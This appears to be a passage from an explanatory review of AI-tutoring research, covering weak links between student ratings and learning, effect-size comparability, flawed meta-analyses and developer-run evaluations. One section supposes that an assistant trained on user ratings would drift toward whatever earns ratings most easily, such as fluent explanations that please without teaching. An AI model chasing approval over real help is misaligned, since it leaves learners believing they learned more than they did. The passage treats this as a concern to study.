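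End-of-course evaluations may be especially insensitive to how much students learned. In *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning*, a 2026 study, average ratings hardly differed between a lecture course and an active-learning version, each with more than 110 responses. The university's system supplied only averages, so the researchers couldn't test the small differences for statistical significance.

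Students' ratings contain some information about how much they learned, but not much. Among Asher's 400 participants, people who rated the feedback as more helpful did somewhat better on the practised skills (a correlation of 0.26), as did those who felt better prepared (0.31). These correlations account for only about 7 to 10% of the variation in scores, and some of that comes from what people already knew. Deslauriers said in 2019 that evaluations seem to be "completely uncorrelated with actual learning", which goes too far if it includes ratings of a single session.

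### What would an assistant learn from ratings?

Developers can use ratings to train an assistant as well as to judge it. In a common method, they collect users' ratings of replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. None of these trials trained a model on its students' ratings, so their results can only suggest what such training would have encouraged.

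Students' ratings would sometimes have pointed to the better option. They would have favoured ChatTutor over ChatGPT in Copenhagen and the Socratic tutor over written explanations in Asher's experiment. They would probably also have favoured GPT Tutor over GPT Base in Turkey. GPT Tutor students scored about five points higher on the exam than GPT Base students, and they gave somewhat more favourable answers about their learning, their exam performance and the usefulness of the practice. Bastani and colleagues did not directly test the differences in these answers, so they may be due to chance.

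But ratings would not have revealed that GPT Base was worse than a textbook. A developer who compares two versions of a chatbot usually has no group of students working without one, and the students who used GPT Base didn't report learning less. Ratings given during practice might have been even more misleading, because GPT Base was then helping students get more problems right.

The session ratings would also not have shown the improvement from Tutor CoPilot, and training a model on them would not have made it more likely to give the suggestions that produced that improvement.

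The results for personalised explanations show how training an AI tutor on students' ratings could go wrong without anyone noticing. The table gives the average helpfulness rating and test score for each kind of feedback in Asher's experiment.

| Feedback | Helpfulness, out of 6 | Practised skills |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic tutor | 5.0 | 54% |
| Personalised explanation | 4.8 | 42% |
| Generic explanation | 4.4 | 48% |
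| Correct answer only | 4.2 | 41% |

The same approaches ranked best and worst on both ratings and scores. But people rated personalised explanations well above the bare answer, even though they learned about as much from either. A company that ruled out the Socratic tutor because of the time it takes, and then went by ratings, would have chosen personalised explanations. Generic explanations produced scores six points higher than personalised ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

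Training an assistant to earn higher ratings could widen such gaps. The assistant will change in whatever way raises ratings most easily, and explaining someone's mistake fluently may be easier than helping that person correct it. The link between ratings and scores, already weak among ordinary replies, might then weaken further. This worry is reasonable, but the trials don't measure how quickly or how much the link would weaken.

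A model could also be trained on the Eedi tutors' edits. It would learn to stop questioning sooner, use fewer emojis and sound less formulaic. Teachers can consider a pupil's understanding as well as mood, so their edits probably contain more information about good teaching than pupils' ratings do. But a teacher reading a conversation is also only predicting what the pupil will remember.

Short unaided tests measure learning more directly than ratings do. In Asher's experiment, the number of practice problems that people solved at the first attempt correlated at 0.58 with their scores on the practised skills, about twice the correlation for ratings. That figure partly reflects ability, so a developer would still need to assign students at random to different versions of a tutor and compare their unaided results. By a standard calculation, about 2,300 sessions with each version would give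 an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference in pass rates, like the one found for Tutor CoPilot. A platform with millions of users could reach that number much more easily than a school trial could.

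## How far can the effect sizes be compared and trusted?

Reported effects range from almost one standard deviation (SD) in the tutor's favour at Harvard to more than a third of an SD against it in Maryland. These results are less comparable than their common unit makes them look, because each figure also depends on what the comparison group did, who set the test and how soon students took it.

| Trial | Compared with | Length | Who set the test | When students took it | Effect |
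|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Active-learning class | One lesson | Researchers | Minutes later | Almost 1 SD, by the team's summary |
| Online fencing problems, Socratic tutor | Written explanations | One session | Researchers | Minutes later | 0.24 SD |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Notes and textbook | Four sessions | Set for the trial | Same session | −0.01 SD |
| Tutor CoPilot | Same tutoring without AI | Two months | Tutoring company | Same session | 4 points more passes |
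| Eedi and LearnLM | Human tutor without AI | Seven weeks | Eedi | Same day | 5.5 points more correct answers |
| Benin City, English | Usual lessons only | Six weeks | Experts working for the programme | As sessions ended | 0.24 SD |
| Benin City, term exam | Usual lessons only | Six weeks | Schools | A day later | 0.21 SD |
| Sierra Leone maths | Ordinary maths lessons | October to December | Company hired by Google | End of trial | 0.26 SD |
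| Taipei programming | Same tutor, fixed problem order | Five months | Set for the course | End of course | 0.15 SD |
| Maryland | Same course without the assistant | One semester | Instructors | End of semester | −0.37 SD |
| Tennessee maths | Usual remedial sessions | Two school years | Publisher of a standardized test | End of year | 0.06 SD a year |

The same result can give different effect sizes depending on how it is converted. Tutor CoPilot's four extra passes per 100 sessions convert to 0.08 or 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the formula.

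The largest gain was measured with a test on the content of a single lesson, and the smallest clear gain in a school subject is so small that it would be hard to detect without thousands of pupils. Differences in tests and timing would tend to produce such a gap even if all the tutors taught equally well. But they can't explain all the variation, because the Turkish trial also used closely matched tests straight after the teaching and found no gain.

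### One tutor, several effect sizes

Two tests can give very different impressions of the same AI tutor without either being wrong. Suppose the tutor raises students' success on reported-speech questions from 50% to 70% and changes nothing else. The average score would rise by 20 percentage points on a ten-question quiz about reported speech, but by only 2 points on a 40-question English exam with four such questions.

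*Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) reports that effects on researchers' own tests and on specialised topic tests are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests. *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses* (Halpin) describes a programme that produced a gain of 0.30 SD on a researcher-made test and 0.05 SD on an independent one. Halpin attributes 68% of that gap to gains on particular questions that don't carry over to other questions about the same subject. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland) analyses question-by-question results from 30 studies. The average gap between the two kinds of test was 0.24 SD, of which 0.15 SD remained unexplained after accounting for how gains varied between questions.

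Kraft's ratio implies that the gain of 0.24 SD on the Benin City programme's own English questions would shrink to between 0.06 and 0.12 SD on a broad exam. The gain on the term exam was 0.21 SD, or 0.13 SD after correcting for missing students. Six weeks of working in English may have improved students' English beyond the topics they covered. But the interval around the exam result is wide enough that the gain could have shrunk by most of the usual amount.

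Effect sizes are also larger when the students in a trial have similar scores. Kraft cites a Chicago tutoring programme whose effect on maths scores was 0.23 SD when researchers divided by the spread of scores in the comparison group, and 0.19 SD when they divided by the national spread. Scores probably vary less among Harvard physics students, or among pupils in remedial maths, than across a whole year group, so the same gain gives a larger effect size when divided by the group's own spread. Some researchers divide by the spread of students' improvements instead of their scores, which can make an effect 1.5 to 3 times as large.

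A short quiz has the opposite effect. Lucky guesses and careless slips widen the spread of its scores, which shrinks the effect size:

measured effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in knowledge. A tutor that raised knowledge by 0.30 SD would show an effect of 0.28 on a long exam with a reliability of 0.9, but only 0.21 on a quiz with a reliability of 0.5. Short end-of-lesson tests show larger effects because they match the lesson closely, but their lower reliability partly offsets this.

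The comparison group matters just as much. If an after-school workbook club raised scores by 0.20 SD compared with going home, an AI tutor by 0.30 and a human tutor by 0.35, the AI tutor's effect would be 0.30 against going home, 0.10 against the club and −0.05 against the human tutor. Kraft gives a similar reason why Head Start, an American preschool programme, showed smaller effects than the earlier Perry Preschool Project. Nearly all of Perry's comparison children stayed at home, while most of Head Start's went to another preschool or childcare centre. As more comparison students use chatbots on their own, the measured effects of AI tutors may shrink for the same reason.

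### What counts as a large effect?

Researchers have long called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jacob Cohen based these labels on a few psychology experiments from the 1960s, mostly with undergraduates, and recommended them only where nothing better was available. Better benchmarks now exist. Kraft collected 747 randomized trials of school programmes that used standardized tests and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. He suggests calling effects below 0.05 small and effects of 0.20 or more large. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) found the same median in 96 randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries.

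| Group of trials | Median effect (SD) | Top tenth starts at (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Kraft, all | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Kraft, up to 100 students | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Kraft, more than 2,000 students | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Evans and Yuan, all | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Evans and Yuan, up to 732 students | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Evans and Yuan, more than 4,974 students | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Failure is also common. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, calculates that 36% of the effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD.

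Small trials report much larger effects, so comparing a trial with others of its own size is fairer. The English gain in Benin City is more than twice the overall median, but its main analysis covers only 654 students. The median for trials of that size is 0.23 SD, almost the same as the Benin City result. Counting all 1,328 students in the lottery puts the trial in a group with a median of 0.14 SD, where its gain is larger than about two thirds of the results. Its multiple-choice test may also have raised the result, since Evans and Yuan found effects twice as large on multiple-choice tests as on open-ended ones. The second-year gain in Tennessee is much smaller, at 0.08 SD, but it is larger than about 70% of the results from Kraft's trials with more than 2,000 students.

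### How 2,000 students become 408

Trials that assign whole classes contain less information than their student numbers suggest. Researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (students per class − 1) × within-class correlation

The within-class correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. For 2,000 students in 50 classes of 40, with a correlation of 0.1:

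design effect = 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9

effective number of students = 2,000 / 4.9 ≈ 408

If this trial found a gain of 0.15 SD, an analysis that ignored how students were grouped into classes would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.24. The correct interval would be about −0.04 to 0.34, which includes zero.

Enlarging the same classes adds little information. With 80 students in each class instead of 40, the trial would have 4,000 students but only as much information as 449 independent students. Adding 50 more classes of 40 would also bring the total to 4,000, but would double the information to that of 816 independent students.

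The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students, but they were grouped in 48 classes. Its interval of 0.03 to 0.49 is therefore about as wide as a trial of 300 individually assigned students would give, even though the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, which normally narrows an interval. Much of the doubt about the Maryland estimates arises in the same way, because students there were grouped by instructor.

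### Large averages from weak studies

Meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education report much larger effects than most of the trials in the table. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 of the 69 studies it reviewed, all published between 2022 and 2024, and found an average effect of 0.70 SD. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan (2025) reported 0.87 from 51 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found 0.57 across 22 publications, and Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* found 1.19 across 52 studies of generative AI. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (Yeo and Lansford, 2025) covered AI of every kind and reported a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, equivalent to about 1.25 SD.

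Human tutoring averages 0.29 SD in randomized trials. If ChatGPT taught two to four times as much as a human tutor, researchers in Turkey and Tennessee would easily have detected a gain.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, set three minimum conditions for interpreting such a study. The study must describe exactly what students did with ChatGPT, report what the comparison group did instead, and use a test that validly measures learning. They checked some of the studies in Deng's meta-analysis and found that only a small minority met all three. They conclude that the pooled figure could be too high or too low.

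*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) checked all 62 studies, which contain 63 comparisons. Only 48 of the comparisons measured learning directly, and in seven of those, students in the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. In one, they translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand, so their results reflected ChatGPT's ability to translate and very little of what they had learned.

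Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the two groups in each comparison had similar teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time. Only six of the 63 comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Of the 27 in which the ChatGPT group did significantly better on a direct, unaided measure of learning, only one clearly met all three.

This criticism is serious, but it doesn't show that the other comparisons were all unfair. Most fell short because the papers left out details, and 43 of the 63 would pass if every missing detail were assumed to meet the standard. Weidlich also co-wrote this second audit, so the two audits are not fully independent. Its standard is also stricter than some decisions require. The Benin City trial would fail the equal-time requirement, but a school could still use it to decide whether to offer the programme.

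Deng and colleagues themselves acknowledged poorly justified sample sizes, weak checks of students' starting level and simplistic tests. Both their review and Wang and Fan's labelled their outcomes "performance", which can include work done with the AI. Lawson and colleagues do not accept this label as a defence of the reviews, because Deng's title refers to learning and Wang and Fan recommended ChatGPT to support learning.

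The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, after hundreds of other papers had cited it. According to the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, the editor pointed to discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis. A separate reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found that the evidence of benefit disappeared once it corrected for studies that probably went unpublished.

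The broadest check, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* by František Bartoš and colleagues, combines 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. Correcting for publication bias cuts the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD, with a 95% credible interval of 0.00 to 0.32. The effects also vary so much that the predicted range for a new study runs from −1.5 to 1.9 SD. If effects follow a bell curve, that range implies that about four in ten are negative, so a school choosing a particular tutor can learn almost nothing from the average.

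The result is less dramatic when AI feedback is compared with human feedback, which is a more demanding test. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies that made this comparison. They estimated that performance was 0.25 SD higher with AI feedback, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.60. The true difference could be zero, but the interval is too wide to establish that the two work equally well.

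*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, designed to be updated every few months to keep up with new research. However, frequent updates don't make dissimilar studies more comparable.

Adak and colleagues reviewed the research on LLM tutors up to August 2026 and sensibly decided not to calculate an average effect. The studies that measured human learning differed in subject, students, length, comparison group and test. Immediate tests, delayed tests and tests of transfer also support different claims, so averaging their results would obscure what each study found. For example, the average of the Harvard and Maryland results is about 0.3 SD, close to the figure for human tutoring, but it doesn't describe the result in either course. Averaging would be more useful for trials that compared similar tutors with the same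 alternative on the same kind of test.

### Missing results and interested testers

Selective publication distorts small trials most. Suppose many teams test a tutor with a true effect of 0.10 SD, each using 100 students, and publish only statistically significant gains. In a trial that small, an estimate has to reach about 0.39 SD to be significant, so every published estimate would be at least about four times the true effect. With 2,000 individually assigned students, the threshold falls to 0.09 SD.

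This may be one reason small trials report larger effects, but probably not the only one. Evans and Yuan found similar median effects in journal articles (0.09 SD) and in working papers and other reports (0.11 SD). They suggest that a pilot may be easier to run well than a large programme.

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder, because researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results. The US Department of Education requires researchers to preregister the trials it funds and report the findings. Kraft found a median effect of 0.03 SD across 49 of these trials. Preregistration isn't the only reason for that low figure, since the department has mainly funded large trials, which tend to find smaller effects.

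Readers who know the original plan can also judge later changes, such as the adjusted analysis behind the Turkish trial's headline figure or the Tutor CoPilot trial's switch from a year-end test to exit tickets.

Many of the tutors' builders also helped to test them, including Kestin at Harvard, Rising Academies in Ghana, and Google in Britain and Sierra Leone. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, found that studies of education programmes by their developers tend to report larger effects than independent ones. One likely cause, according to a summary of that study by the research society SREE (2020), is that a developer can shelve a disappointing study or leave out its weakest results, whereas independent researchers usually have to give their funder a report whatever they find. Developers may also be better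 at getting their own product to work. That part of the gain would be real, but a school without their help might not achieve it.

Some of the trials had safeguards. In Sierra Leone, for example, an outside firm set the tests. This guards against a slanted test, but it doesn't stop a company from withholding a bad result.

Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh expects such companies to become the main source of trusted evidence. In the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, he argues that weak academic research has left a gap that Google is filling with its own trials. OpenAI has also developed measures of learning for ChatGPT's Study Mode. His worry about commercial evidence is reasonable, but he goes too far in calling the existing evidence base "completely contaminated". Some trials used tests that the people running them did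 not control, such as the term exam in Benin City and the standardized test in Tennessee.

### Would newer models change the results?

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or models of similar ability, and AI has improved greatly since. Findings about the quality of the AI's answers are the most out of date. In one early study, GPT-3.5 explained the faults in 30 student programs, and half of its explanations contained a false statement. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and reports a later comparison between OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants, who gave feedback on 90 answers to programming questions. o1's feedback scored higher on average, although one assistant often wrote the best feedback. Newer models have since surpassed o1.

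Better models would remove much of the harm that wrong answers caused in the Turkish trial. But they could also make copying more tempting, because copied answers would nearly always earn full marks on practice problems.

Findings about what students retain once the help stops may last longer. Chen and colleagues review three randomized trials of AI feedback that bear on this:

- In a programming course with 257 students, GPT-4 explained error messages during the first half of each module. Students with the explanations got higher scores and were less likely to get stuck, but almost all of these benefits disappeared when the explanations stopped.
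- Among 248 programming students, 81% of those who got feedback from GPT-4o rated it very or extremely useful. On a final test without it, they finished faster (27 minutes against 33) but didn't score detectably higher.
- Feedback from GPT-3.5 helped 459 secondary-school students to revise an English essay, with a gain of 0.19 SD. On a new essay, the gain was 0.13 SD and could have been due to chance.

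Three models of different ability produced a broadly similar pattern, which suggests that a more capable model won't automatically make students better at working alone. But all three gave feedback on students' work, and a tutor that holds a conversation might do better. Bartoš and colleagues likewise found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023. But their comparison covers many kinds of AI and many weak studies, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

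Low use depends even less on how well a model can explain mathematics. About 85% of the Maryland students with access never opened the assistant, so better answers would not have reached them. Newer models could still help if they allow a different kind of tutor, such as one that detects when a pupil is stuck and starts the conversation itself. To separate the effect of the model from that of the teaching instructions, researchers could randomly give students an old or a new model with the same instructions, then test everyone without AI.
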